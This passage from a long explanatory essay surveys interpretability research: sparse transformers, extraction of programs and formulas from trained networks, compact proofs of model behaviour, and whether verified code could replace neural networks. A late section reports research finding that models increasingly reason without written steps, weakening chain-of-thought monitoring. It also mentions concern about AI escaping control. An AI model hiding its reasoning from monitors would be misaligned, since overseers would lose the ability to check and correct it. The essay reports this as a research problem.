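Hardware is part of the reason. Current AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. A chip built for scattered weights would need extra wiring to send each one to the right place, so it couldn't fit as much computing power. Better training methods might fix other inefficiencies, such as many neurons becoming permanently inactive, but the team still considers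 sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities."

The penalty applies to running the model as a sparse network. If someone turned the quotation circuit into a line of Python, it would run on any processor with almost no computation. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the black box helps with learning a skill but not with running it. That would hold for this skill, although developers would still have to pay for the training.

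The paper also measures a tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy, which Rudin doubts is general. In a network of fixed size, having fewer nonzero weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights did better on both, but took still more compute.

One way to avoid this tradeoff is to keep using the ordinary model and train a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. When they changed the quotation type in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well, and they call the results preliminary.

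### Can people understand single weights?

A circuit explains one task at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) whether a single weight has a simple role across all the text a model handles.

They set one weight to zero and looked for the places in a text where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions as candidate descriptions of those places. One might return "true" wherever the current token is a number. To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function returned "true", and then only where it returned "false".

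Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only in the described places leaves an increase of 2, those places account for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 9, the other places account for 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it is 80%. A description passes if it scores at least 75% and covers no more than half of the text.

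The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and an ordinary model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model:

| Model | Weights that passed on one new text | Weights that passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
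| Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many explainable weights. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed in the sparse models.

Still, 85% of the weights tested in OpenAI's model didn't pass reliably. That figure could understate how much people can understand, because some of these weights may belong to a readable circuit without having a simple role of their own. It could also overstate how much people can understand, because a passing description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

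### Why the two costs differ so much

| | Steerling-8B | OpenAI's sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| What people can read | How concepts add up to a token's score | Small circuits for simple tasks |
| What they can't | How the network detects a concept, what the unknown concepts mean, and the remainder | Most single weights and any complex behaviour |
| Size | 8 billion parameters | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
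| Cost | About 10% below the average score of models with 2 to 16 times the compute | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for equal ability |

Guide Labs could keep the performance loss small because it left most of the computation unrestricted. The transformer can detect football by any method, as long as the result can be expressed largely through the concepts. OpenAI's rule restricts every layer, including the ones that do the detecting. Like Guide Labs, ProtoQuant and AsymMirai in the previous section made only the end of a network readable, so this part of the pattern is the same for images and text.

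The two penalties are measured differently, but the scaling curves allow a rough conversion. If α is −0.060, as Madsen and colleagues found for ordinary left-to-right models, a model with a hundredth of the compute has a loss about 32% higher, and one with a thousandth has a loss about 51% higher. A developer with a fixed budget who switched to sparse training could expect an increase of roughly that size, which would matter a great deal for adoption.

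Two projects aren't enough to show that deeper readability always carries a larger penalty. They differ in size, training text and method, and much of OpenAI's penalty comes from using one way of making a network readable on chips that weren't designed for it. Drori's sparse model suggests a compromise, combining a sparse core with an ordinary output head, nearly the reverse of Steerling-8B. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that it loses less capability than a fully sparse model.

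Neither of these 2026 follow-ups removes the compute penalty or produces a deeply readable model close to the size of Steerling-8B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still listed incomplete explanations and the difficulty of scaling among the field's open problems.

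## How much of a trained network has been turned into code?

The circuit that closes quotation marks does the work of one line of Python, but the researchers who found it left it in the network. Other teams have written such replacement code, first for recurrent networks that keep only a few numbers in memory and later for language models with 3 billion weights. So far, the larger the network, the smaller the part they have replaced.

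### From a small recurrent network to Python

The adder in the first section came from a system called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). Michaud and colleagues give it example inputs and correct outputs for a task, and it does the rest automatically:

1. It trains recurrent networks of different sizes to find the smallest one that gets every test example right. Each network consists of two functions. One computes the next internal state from the current state and the next input, and the other computes the output from the state.
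2. It simplifies the weights. Stretching or rotating the internal states doesn't affect the outputs if the weights change to compensate, so many sets of weights do the same job. MIPS looks for a simple set and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It replaces the states with whole numbers or bits. If the states fall at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 5.
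4. It writes down a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. The network is now a *finite state machine*.
5. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

Call the adder's two bits a (the digit just written) and b (the carry). If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the table has 16 rows, one for each combination of the four bits. The search reduces them to

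new a = b XOR c XOR d

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads them in binary, lowest digit first, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first digits add up to 2, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The second digits and the carry also add up to 2, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again. The third digits are both 0, so it writes the carried 1. The output is 0, 0, 1, which is 4.

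MIPS matches each cluster of states to a pair of bits by trying every possible assignment and keeping the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters allow 24 assignments, but a network that stored four bits would have 16 clusters and about 21 trillion assignments, so larger networks would need a better method for this step.

A program may be unreadable without the simplification in step 2. For example, MIPS's program for adding up the last five numbers is initially made up of lines such as "next_d = -b+e-x+472", but the simplified version stores the last five numbers and adds them.

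Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, such as adding, shifting and comparing short lists of numbers. For 32 of them, it produced a program with 100% accuracy and no neural components. But the researchers had already dropped any task that their recurrent networks couldn't learn perfectly, so 32 out of 62 is how often MIPS could extract an algorithm that a network had already learned.

They also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in January 2024, with a sample input and output and three attempts at each. It solved 30, including 19 that MIPS also solved. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and neither solved the remaining 19. The comparison is now only of historical interest, because language models have become far better at programming. Even then, they warned that the benchmark could never show MIPS outperforming a language model, because such models could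 already write much more complicated programs.

MIPS failed in two main ways. In some networks, the states were too noisy to fall on a clean grid, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no short formula fitted. This happened with the network trained to compute the difference between two absolute values, though a person could still have guessed the rule from the table. Other networks, such as the one trained to find the most frequent number in a list, stored a continuous quantity, so they had no finite table to extract.

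Small changes to a task were enough to make MIPS fail. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. One reason may be that, for tables of whole numbers, it only tries formulas of up to six symbols, and the schoolbook rule for a digit in base 3, (a + b + carry) mod 3, takes seven. All 32 successes came from networks whose state had seven numbers or fewer.

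### Extracting programs from transformers

Most language models are transformers, whose internal values are harder to separate. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by designing a transformer that is easy to take apart. Each attention head copies a single number from one position, and each arithmetic unit reads only two numbers. The choices of which positions and numbers to use start as weighted mixtures and become definite during training. Software then checks whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy from one place back", and searches for a formula for each arithmetic unit.

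One task was to say whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. After simplification, the extracted program was

y = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is right for all four pairs of bits. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, the extracted programs scored 100% on 20. Binary addition was one of the exceptions, at 99%. On a particle moving in a magnetic field, the score was 2%. The method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't do. Zhang and colleagues say that their design deliberately gives up some of a transformer's flexibility, so these results don't tell us whether an ordinary transformer would yield a program.

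Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with small, ordinary transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do, such as selecting earlier positions and combining the information at those positions.

The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, with a variable for every path information can take through the layers. The number of paths grows rapidly with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines and a four-layer model became one of 16,201,616. A second stage removes whatever hardly affects the answers and, where possible, replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "is equal to". This reduced both programs to three lines, which count the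 characters and choose the most frequent.

Another extracted program copies a string in which no letter occurs twice. For each position in the string, it records the preceding letter. To choose the next letter, it finds the position whose recorded letter matches the one it last wrote, and copies the letter at that position. For example, after copying the C in "CATS", it finds the position that follows C and writes A.

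The team trained models on strings of up to 50 characters and tested them on strings of up to 150. On 22 of the 28 tasks, they found a model that handled the longer strings, and they extracted programs for 17 of these. They extracted none for the six tasks where they found no such model. They had expected this, because a network that has learned a general rule should contain a short program, while one that relies on a patchwork of shortcuts may not. If it doesn't, better extraction software wouldn't help. Huang and colleagues think an entire language model probably couldn't be written as a simple RASP program, but it might contain such programs for particular skills.

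Some of their programs still include learned parts. The list-sorting program uses a table of numbers and a function from the original network, and the researchers explained each by looking at how it behaves.

### Searching for a formula

Several of these systems rely on symbolic regression, which can also replace part of a network with an equation. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes software that records the inputs and outputs of the chosen part, then searches for a formula that predicts the outputs from the inputs.

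The search imitates evolution. It starts with groups of random formulas and repeatedly picks a few to compare on accuracy and simplicity. It copies the winner with a small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a times sign, or swaps pieces between two good formulas. At the end, it has the most accurate formula of each length and chooses between them with

score = (fall in log error) / (increase in length).

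Suppose two more symbols reduce the error from 0.1 to 0.001. The score is log(100)/2, or about 2.3. If another four symbols only reduce it to 0.0009, the score is about 0.03. The search therefore selects the shorter formula, since the longer one is probably fitting noise.

Tan and colleagues tried this on simulated particles that attract or repel each other. They trained a network in which one part computes a message for each pair of particles and another part predicts each particle's motion from the sum of its messages, so the messages must act as forces. Symbolic regression on the messages found formulas that matched the true force law in all four systems tested, including a spring and electric charges, but it failed when applied directly to the raw data. The network makes the search smaller because the formula for each part can be found separately. If each part has 1,000 candidate formulas,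 the search covers 2,000 candidates instead of a million combinations.

The researchers knew the right answer in advance in these tests. In 2020, Cranmer and others had used the method to find a new formula for the density of dark matter, which was more accurate than formulas designed by hand. But extraction recovers what the network learned, which may not be the law of nature. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which transformers predicted planetary motion accurately, but the force laws recovered from their predictions varied from sample to sample, and none was Newton's.

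A formula can also outperform the network it came from. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the network made the best predictions on the one trajectory it had trained on, but the version with formulas had a much lower average error over 200 new ones. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that code need not perform worse, at least where a short law governs the data.

The method got less far with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each of its 28 layers contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token's list of numbers separately. These lists are too long for a formula search, so Tan and colleagues compressed the block's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, then fitted one formula to each of the 8.

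They measured the damage by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the text was as hard to predict as a choice between 10 equally likely tokens. Replacing one block raised perplexity by 0.44. Replacing four raised it by up to 3 points, a loss increase of about 10%, and made the model about 10% faster. Compressing the numbers while keeping the original blocks raised perplexity nearly as much, so most of the increase came from the compression and not from the formulas. Attention and the remaining blocks stayed neural.

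### Programs in place of attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (June 2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas used a language model to write replacement code for attention heads. An attention head assigns weights that determine how much each token in a sentence draws on the others. These weights form a grid with a row for each token.

The researchers recorded these grids on simple children's stories and showed a summary of them to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts the grid. After seeing its best and worst predictions, it had one chance to revise the function. The score for a program is its overlap with the real grid:

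overlap = sum of the smaller values / sum of the larger values,

comparing the two grids cell by cell. Suppose that a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 54%.

The library of 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 to generate. The team then let each head use whichever program in the library scored best for it, nearly always one written for a different head. The average overlap was 79% for Llama-3B, the largest model. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the paper gives 69% in its main text and 61% in an appendix.

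Hayes and colleagues then ran three of the models with programs in place of some heads, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the stories rose by an average of about 16%, so the models gave correct tokens a probability about 14% lower. On six multiple-choice tests, the models did about as well as before with 30–40% of their heads replaced. Each test had only 200 questions, though, so a drop of a few percentage points could have been chance.

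The programs may not be doing the work of a third of the heads, because many of these heads may do little to begin with. When the researchers deleted the same heads instead of replacing them, GPT-2 scored nearly the same on the tests until about half of the heads were gone, and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, until about a third were. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, which is easy to program and seems to contribute little. The perplexity results are better evidence for the programs. Replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter of the heads. Programs of the wrong type increased perplexity more than tenfold within the first 5–10% of heads.

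The share of heads replaced also overstates how much of the network has become code. A program determines only where a head looks. The network's own weights still determine what information the head copies from there, and all the feed-forward blocks remain. In GPT-2, the weights that determine where heads look make up about 11% of the total, so replacing a quarter of the heads turns roughly 3% of the model's weights into code. Even this code may rely on neural networks, because the programs could call spaCy, a software library whose standard grammar parsers are small trained networks.

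McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced a different part of the network, its encoding of the input, with a single equation. The equation gives each item one list of numbers for what it is and another for its position, multiplies the two lists, and adds the results for all the items. After the replacement, the rest of the network behaved much as before. They found such structure in seven language models, the largest with 27 billion weights, on material such as arithmetic and logic. But the lists of numbers come from training, and the part that turns the representation into an answer is still neural.

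### Tested or proved

The adder is the only one of these extracted programs that has a proof of correctness. For the Dafny proof mentioned earlier, Michaud and colleagues had to add by hand the statements that must hold each time the loop runs. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, but the published version covers only numbers with exactly ten digits and ignores a carry out of the last place. There are about a million pairs of such numbers, so a computer could have tested them all. A proof is more valuable for longer numbers, because with 64 digits there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs, too many to test.

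Dafny checked the program against a specification of addition, not against the network. Once the proof exists, the program can replace the network even if the two don't match exactly. This only works if someone can specify what the program should do. People can do that for adding or sorting, but nobody has a specification for an attention head in Llama-3B, so code for that head can only be judged by how well it matches the network, including its mistakes.

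The other studies compared programs with networks or correct answers on a sample of inputs. If two programs agree on n independent random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3/n of such inputs. For example, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents translated a network that plays the computer game Breakout into a Python program, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. If those states were an independent random sample, we could be 95% confident that the two disagree in less than about 0.006% of such states, or 60 in a million. Sampling gives much less evidence about unusual situations, which are often the ones a safety proof is supposed to cover.

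Huang and colleagues used a much looser standard, counting a program as a success if it made all the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of the sampled strings. They also proved that the network and its first, unsimplified program are exactly equivalent if a rescaling step in each layer can be replaced by a linear one, but in practice this condition holds only approximately. For the four-layer model, the theorem would apply to the 16-million-line program, while the three-line version that people can read has only been tested.

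None of the extraction studies above includes a proof that its short program matches the trained network. Such a proof would require a precise formal description of both, including how the computer rounds numbers. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a framework for defining neural networks, running them and proving claims about them, all inside Lean.

### The largest network replaced in full

| Study | Network | What became code | How the researchers checked it |
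|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Recurrent, with a state of up to 7 numbers | All of it | 100% accuracy on the task; proof for the adder |
| Zhang and colleagues | Transformers designed for extraction | All of it | Accuracy on test examples |
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary transformers with up to 4 layers | All of it, with some learned parts left in the code | Same predictions on at least 90% of sampled strings |
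| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Up to 7 of 28 feed-forward blocks | Perplexity |
| Hayes and colleagues | Models of up to 3 billion weights | Where 30–40% of heads look | Overlap, perplexity and multiple-choice tests |

In the largest example found of code completely replacing an ordinarily trained network, Huang and colleagues replaced a four-layer transformer that identifies the most frequent character in its input. The models in that study used at most 256 numbers per token, so the layers of a four-layer model would have no more than about 3 million weights, about 500 times fewer than Qwen2.5-1.5B has. The Breakout network has only 20,486 weights, and it doesn't count as ordinarily trained because an AI wrote its weights directly.

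Counting weights also overstates how much has been extracted. The four-layer transformer had far more capacity than it needed, and a programmer could have written its three lines of code without looking at the network. The same is true of nearly all the tasks in the first three rows of the table. The dark matter formula is an exception, because nobody knew it before a network helped to find it, but it fits on one line.

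## Can everything a network has learned be written as checkable code?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the black box helps only with learning. Their argument doesn't depend on how much code researchers have extracted so far. Its two premises are that a network's smoothness gives it an advantage only during training, and that conventional software can run about as efficiently as the network. Both are plausible, but even together they don't show that verified software could replace a network without loss.

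A network can always be written as code, because its multiplications and additions are already a program, but that program is no easier to prove anything about. The proposal requires a different program that gives equally good answers and has a structure that supports a proof. Smoothness explains how training finds good weights, and the point about efficiency concerns only how fast a program runs. Someone could accept both points and still think that, for some skills, every program that works as well as the network is just as hard to verify.

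Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a safe system must have a proof of its safety. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof in that theory. Since even the largest computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. But this puts no useful limit on the proof's length. Bayesian Investor objects that the reasoning assumes unlimited computing power to search for proofs. Checking every case is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token texts has about 4,700 digits. A usable proof has to cover many cases at once, and whether it can do so depends on how the program works.

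### What a proof about a network costs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this on networks small enough to check completely. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

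The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the answer.

They used this explanation to write proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of cases by 64, and they could only manage lists of up to four numbers.

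A shorter proof uses the fact that the network's calculation is a sum of separate paths. Because of how attention averages its inputs, a network that gets certain simple lists right must also get more complicated ones right. For the list 12, 30, 50, 7, it is enough to check lists ending in 7 that contain only 50, 7 and 12, or only 50, 7 and 30. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation and assume the worst case wherever it leaves something out.

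| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple lists | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Checking only the simple lists takes about four million times less work and still gives a fairly good guarantee. Reducing the work by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee to 70%, although the networks' actual accuracy doesn't change. Some other short proofs guarantee almost nothing. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee is tighter for networks that follow the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks.

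Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". For example, they simplified each of several matrices that the network multiplies together. Simplifying the product directly causes only a small error, but a proof that simplifies the matrices one by one has to assume that their errors reinforce each other in the worst possible way. This made the error limit orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee useless. The problem would get worse in a deep network. If each of 20 layers could double an error, the limit would grow about a million-fold, even if the errors cancelled out in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up.

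A conventional program for the same task keeps the first number and replaces it whenever a larger one appears. A short proof shows that this works for lists of any length. The program is slightly more accurate than the networks and much easier to verify, so Tegmark and Omohundro's conclusion holds for this skill. But it holds because people already know a simple method for finding the largest number, which doesn't show that every trained network has a simple equivalent.

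### The argument from size

A language model also stores many facts, which take up space in any format. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated how much space facts need by training language models of many sizes on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer.

The details were random, so no rule could predict them. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so any program needs log₂(67,200), or about 16 bits, to record it. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated from how accurately the models reproduced the details that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

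At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store

8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes.

At 40 bytes per line, source text of that size would have 50 million lines. That size is enough only if the text wastes no space, which would make it unreadable. A readable line such as `birthday["Anya Forger"] = "1996-10-02"` uses 38 bytes to record about 16 bits. At that rate, 16 billion bits would need a billion lines, or about 40 gigabytes.

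Other estimates of the constant differ. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would mean 90 million densely packed lines. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in a different set-up, which would be 20 million lines.

All these figures measure how much a model can store under favourable conditions, and a real model may contain much less. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored up to 20 times fewer useful facts. The argument from size is therefore accurate only to within about an order of magnitude. It still rules out shrinking an entire language model to a program like the adder, unless the program leaves out most of what the model has learned.

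The proposal could still work if the code were very long, since people wouldn't have to read it. The packed facts would even take up less space than the network. Allen-Zhu and Li could store each weight in 8 bits without losing capacity, so a network with 8 billion weights would take up 8 gigabytes. Length is a problem mainly if the proof has to grow with the code.

### Facts in a database

The facts a network has learned don't have to be written as code. A programmer can put them in a database table and write a short program to look them up. The specification might be that, for every name in the table, the program returns the value stored next to it. The same proof covers a table with ten rows or a billion. It doesn't show that the stored values are true, but people can check and correct them one at a time.

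Looking up facts outside the model could even improve performance. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which language models were unreliable at recalling less popular facts, but could answer when they retrieved the information from an outside source.

However, "a short program and a large table" also describes a neural network, with the weights as the table. A programmer could prove that the program multiplies and adds correctly for any set of weights, but that would establish almost nothing about the network's behaviour. A row in a table of birthdays affects only answers about one person, while a single weight can affect answers on many unrelated subjects. Moving knowledge into a database therefore helps only if the knowledge comes in pieces that people can check separately.

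Li concludes from his results that better training methods can pack skills such as reasoning and following instructions into fewer parameters, but not obscure facts. He tested models on 1,400 questions whose answers nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as the year in which a museum opened. Larger models knew more of the answers, but across 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. On broad exams, however, he reports that a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters matches a 2023 model with 70 billion.

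This is encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that a database may be able to hold most of what makes these models large. But researchers have only compressed the skills into smaller networks, not turned them into programs. A model with 7 billion weights is still nearly a million times larger than the ones for which Gross and colleagues struggled to find short proofs.

Much of what remains is judgement that is neither a fact nor a short procedure. Take the sentence "The nurse told the patient that she could go home." Most readers take "she" to be the patient, because it is usually patients who are waiting for permission to leave. If a colleague had just taken over the nurse's shift, they might decide that "she" is the nurse. A programmer could add a rule for each consideration, but the list has no obvious end, and the rules would need weights for cases where they conflict, which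 would make the code start to resemble a neural network.

Even if someone wrote such a program, it is hard to say what they should prove about it. A proof checker can't use a specification like "Choose the reading that a sensible person would choose." A proof could instead cover only safety. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that even an inscrutable AI could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. A chess program, for example, could have a verified part that allows only legal moves and an opaque table of learned numbers that chooses among them. The program would be guaranteed to make only legal moves, but it would use a black box for execution as well as learning.

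### What experts couldn't put into words

Programmers have tried to turn expert judgement into code before. The *expert systems* of the 1970s and 1980s applied rules that knowledge engineers wrote down after interviewing human specialists. Their designers kept the rules separate from the code that used them. This worked for some narrow jobs, especially when the experts were articulate, but getting the knowledge out of people was so slow and difficult that researchers called the problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

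One reason was *tacit knowledge*, which people use but can't put into words. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a book chapter on learning such models from data instead of from experts, gives chess as an example. Every serious computer chess project had human advisers, but no good chess program relied mainly on experts' rules, because human chess expertise is "notoriously inarticulable".

The failure of interviews with experts is a better argument against asking an AI to write down what it knows than against extracting that knowledge from its weights. An AI may be no better than a chess expert at explaining its own judgement. But researchers, or another AI, can extract knowledge without relying on the network's explanations. They can read and change every weight and run the network on millions of cases, which no knowledge engineer could do with a grandmaster. So the interviews may have failed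 even though there were rules to find, but the results of extraction so far, described in the previous section, don't show that most skills have simple rules behind them.

Chess also shows that code can match a skill without copying it. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls that the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search and made little use of learning. It could look far enough ahead that nobody had to extract a grandmaster's intuition. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that conventional software can do what looks like a job for a black box. Go programs, however, took another 20 years to match the best human players, and they needed learning as well as search. They played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

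Sutton argues that methods which use growing amounts of computation, through search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He cites speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. This is a strong objection to writing a translator or an image classifier by hand, but a weaker one to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, which would use learning to make the discovery and put only the result into code.

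Another of Sutton's claims is harder for them to avoid. He writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because they reflect a complex world. If most of what a network learns is also that complex, no simple program will capture it, whoever or whatever writes it. But Sutton infers this from the failures of systems that people designed, and he doesn't measure how complex trained networks are. The adder and the networks that found the largest number turned out to be simple inside. His claim is more convincing for vision and everyday language, where decades of attempts to write the rules by hand fell behind learning.

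### Does the exportable share grow with intelligence?

Tegmark expects the difficulty to shrink as AI improves. He conjectures that more intelligent systems can export a larger share of their knowledge as code, and in his November 2025 talk he supported this by comparing people with cats, which can't code at all. If the trend continues, AI systems close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing what they know and exporting it as provably safe code.

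Cats and people are only two data points, so the difference between them may not be part of a trend. Cats have no language, and the ability to write down knowledge might appear once a species can use symbols and then improve little. Chess is some evidence for this, because a grandmaster knows far more than a beginner, but much of the extra knowledge can't be put into words. An AI might still do better than a person at writing down what it knows, because it could draft a program, compare the program's output with its own answers on a million cases, and correct the differences. It might also be able to inspect its own weights.

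Even if the conjecture is true, the loss from switching to code could grow. Suppose a network has 100 units of knowledge and can export 20% of them, and a later network has 1,000 and can export 50%. The exported code would grow from 20 units to 500, making it much more useful, but the knowledge left behind would also grow, from 80 units to 500. Developers who deployed the code would give up a smaller share of the network's knowledge but a larger amount.

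The conjecture also adds to the worry in the 2023 paper that AI may learn to export all its knowledge only when it is too late to keep it under control. If the share of knowledge an AI can export grows with its intelligence, the method works worst while AI is weak enough to be relatively safe, and developers have to build a very capable black box before they can replace it.

Extracting the knowledge with a separate AI might avoid this, since the network wouldn't have to understand itself. The extractor might still have to be very capable, though perhaps only at this one job. In 2023, Bayesian Investor suspected that proofs would be intractable for anything more powerful than GPT-4, even after someone had translated the network into conventional software. He had no strong argument for this and thought researchers should try anyway. If he is right, proofs are already intractable for today's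 leading models.

Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. This makes it easier to verify code once someone has the code and its specification, but the success rate doesn't measure how much of its own knowledge an AI can write as code.

Other evidence suggests that stronger models need to write down less of their thinking. Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, which people can read to see what the model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models do without these steps, and concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a news report by 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked without writing out steps,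 it solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way.

This trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. A programmer trying to turn a model's written reasoning into code would therefore find more and more of the method missing.

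But GPT-6 Astra may still be able to write a good program for a type of problem that it solves without visible steps, just as people who can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads can usually write down how they did it. AISI's test doesn't measure whether it can. A more direct test of Tegmark's conjecture would have successive models write ordinary programs, with no neural network inside, for tasks that the models do well themselves. If he is right, each generation's programs should come closer to the performance of the model that wrote them.

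## Can programs replace neural networks in open-ended tasks?

In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues extrapolated from the success of interpretable vision models to robotic surgeons. If an interpretable robotic surgeon need not be worse than a black box, nobody has to choose between an accurate robot that nobody understands and a less accurate human.

Their inference assumes that if readable models can recognise what is in a picture, they can also decide what to do about it. Naming the organ in a photo requires only one answer, whereas a surgeon makes thousands of small movements, each of which changes what they see next, and has to cope when a blood vessel isn't in its usual place.

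In the same survey, Rudin and colleagues are much less confident about models that act. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and *reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward. They write that they know of no general, well-performing interpretable method for reinforcement learning with deep networks. One of their open questions is when a readable policy as good as the black box exists. So the claim about the surgeon is a conjecture. It also doesn't imply that a conventional program could perform surgery, because an interpretable surgeon could still be a neural network.

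### What changes when a model acts

A classifier's mistake on one photo doesn't affect how it labels the next, but an agent's mistake can affect the rest of its task. Suppose an agent earns one point per step until it makes a serious mistake, which ends the task, and that it makes one every 1,000 steps on average. In a task of 100 steps, it loses about 5 of the 100 possible points. In a task ten times as long, it loses about 370 of 1,000, which is more than 70 times as many.

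A program that agrees with a network 99.9% of the time would pass most of the tests that researchers have used for extracted code. But if the remaining 0.1% includes serious mistakes, the program could still be a poor replacement for an agent on long tasks.

Mistakes also lead to unfamiliar situations. A careful driver doesn't let the car head for a wall, so a program that learns by copying that driver has no example to follow if it drifts off course.

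Finally, nobody can list all the inputs to an open-ended task in advance, the way Gross and colleagues could for the networks that picked the largest of four numbers. A proof that an agent will succeed has to cover every sequence of situations the agent might get into, so it needs a formal description of how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions.

### Decision trees that copy a game player

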